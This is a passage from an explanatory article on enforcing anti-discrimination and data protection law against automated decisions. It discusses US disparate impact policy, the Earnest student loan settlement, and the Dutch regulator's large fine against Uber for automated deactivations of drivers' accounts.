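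The federal government has become less willing to use this kind of evidence. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and the federal employment regulator then began closing such complaints. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the order did not stop applicants from suing on their own behalf. The Supreme Court has also allowed such claims under the laws on age discrimination and housing. However, employers have an easier defence in age cases, and two federal appeals courts, whose decisions do not bind Judge Lin, have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age law.

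Claims about ordinary loans have weaker legal support. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer lending, proposed removing disparate impact from its rules on credit discrimination. Mortgage applicants can still use the housing law, and some states have their own rules.

In July 2025, for example, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had not tested the model for such effects. She also alleged that it gave some refused applicants inaccurate reasons. The disparity supported one part of the case and the inaccurate reasons another, but penalising the company required a public official with legal powers.

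### The fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. This is the largest penalty for automated decisions so far, and it did not depend on fairness metrics or explanation methods. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers whom it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. It could also permanently deactivate drivers whose ratings stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were closed.

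The case began when 171 French drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. It had already fined Uber €10 million and €290 million for other violations raised in the same complaint.

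Uber has appealed and disputes much of this account. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions, which could still cost a driver several days' income. In a separate case in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's fraud deactivations had been little more than symbolic.

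The authority based the fine on Uber's size as well as its conduct. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. A company as large as Uber could ignore a penalty that only matched the lost earnings of a few hundred drivers.

The violations concerned procedure and notice, so the authority had to establish whether a person had reviewed the deactivations and what Uber had told the drivers. An investigator can answer these factual questions from company records. The authority did not have to decide whether the software judged drivers accurately or treated some groups worse than others, so Uber could not defend itself by choosing a better metric or producing a more convincing explanation of its fraud scores.

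The French drivers' right to information still mattered because they used it to build a complaint, which an organisation with more resources then took to a regulator that could demand records and impose a fine. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, helped the drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work, and that this eventually led to the investigation.

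Enforcing procedure also has limits. A company could have a person consider each deactivation, as required, and still close the accounts of honest drivers because the fraud model is wrong or the rating threshold is too strict. If the reviewer approves everything, the regulator must decide the harder question of whether the review was meaningful. To show that a carefully reviewed system treats one group worse, the regulator would still have to compare groups.

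Six years passed between the first complaint against Uber and the fine, and the appeal may take several more. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the Dutch authority, but the fine goes to the Dutch state and does not compensate drivers for lost income. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek that compensation.
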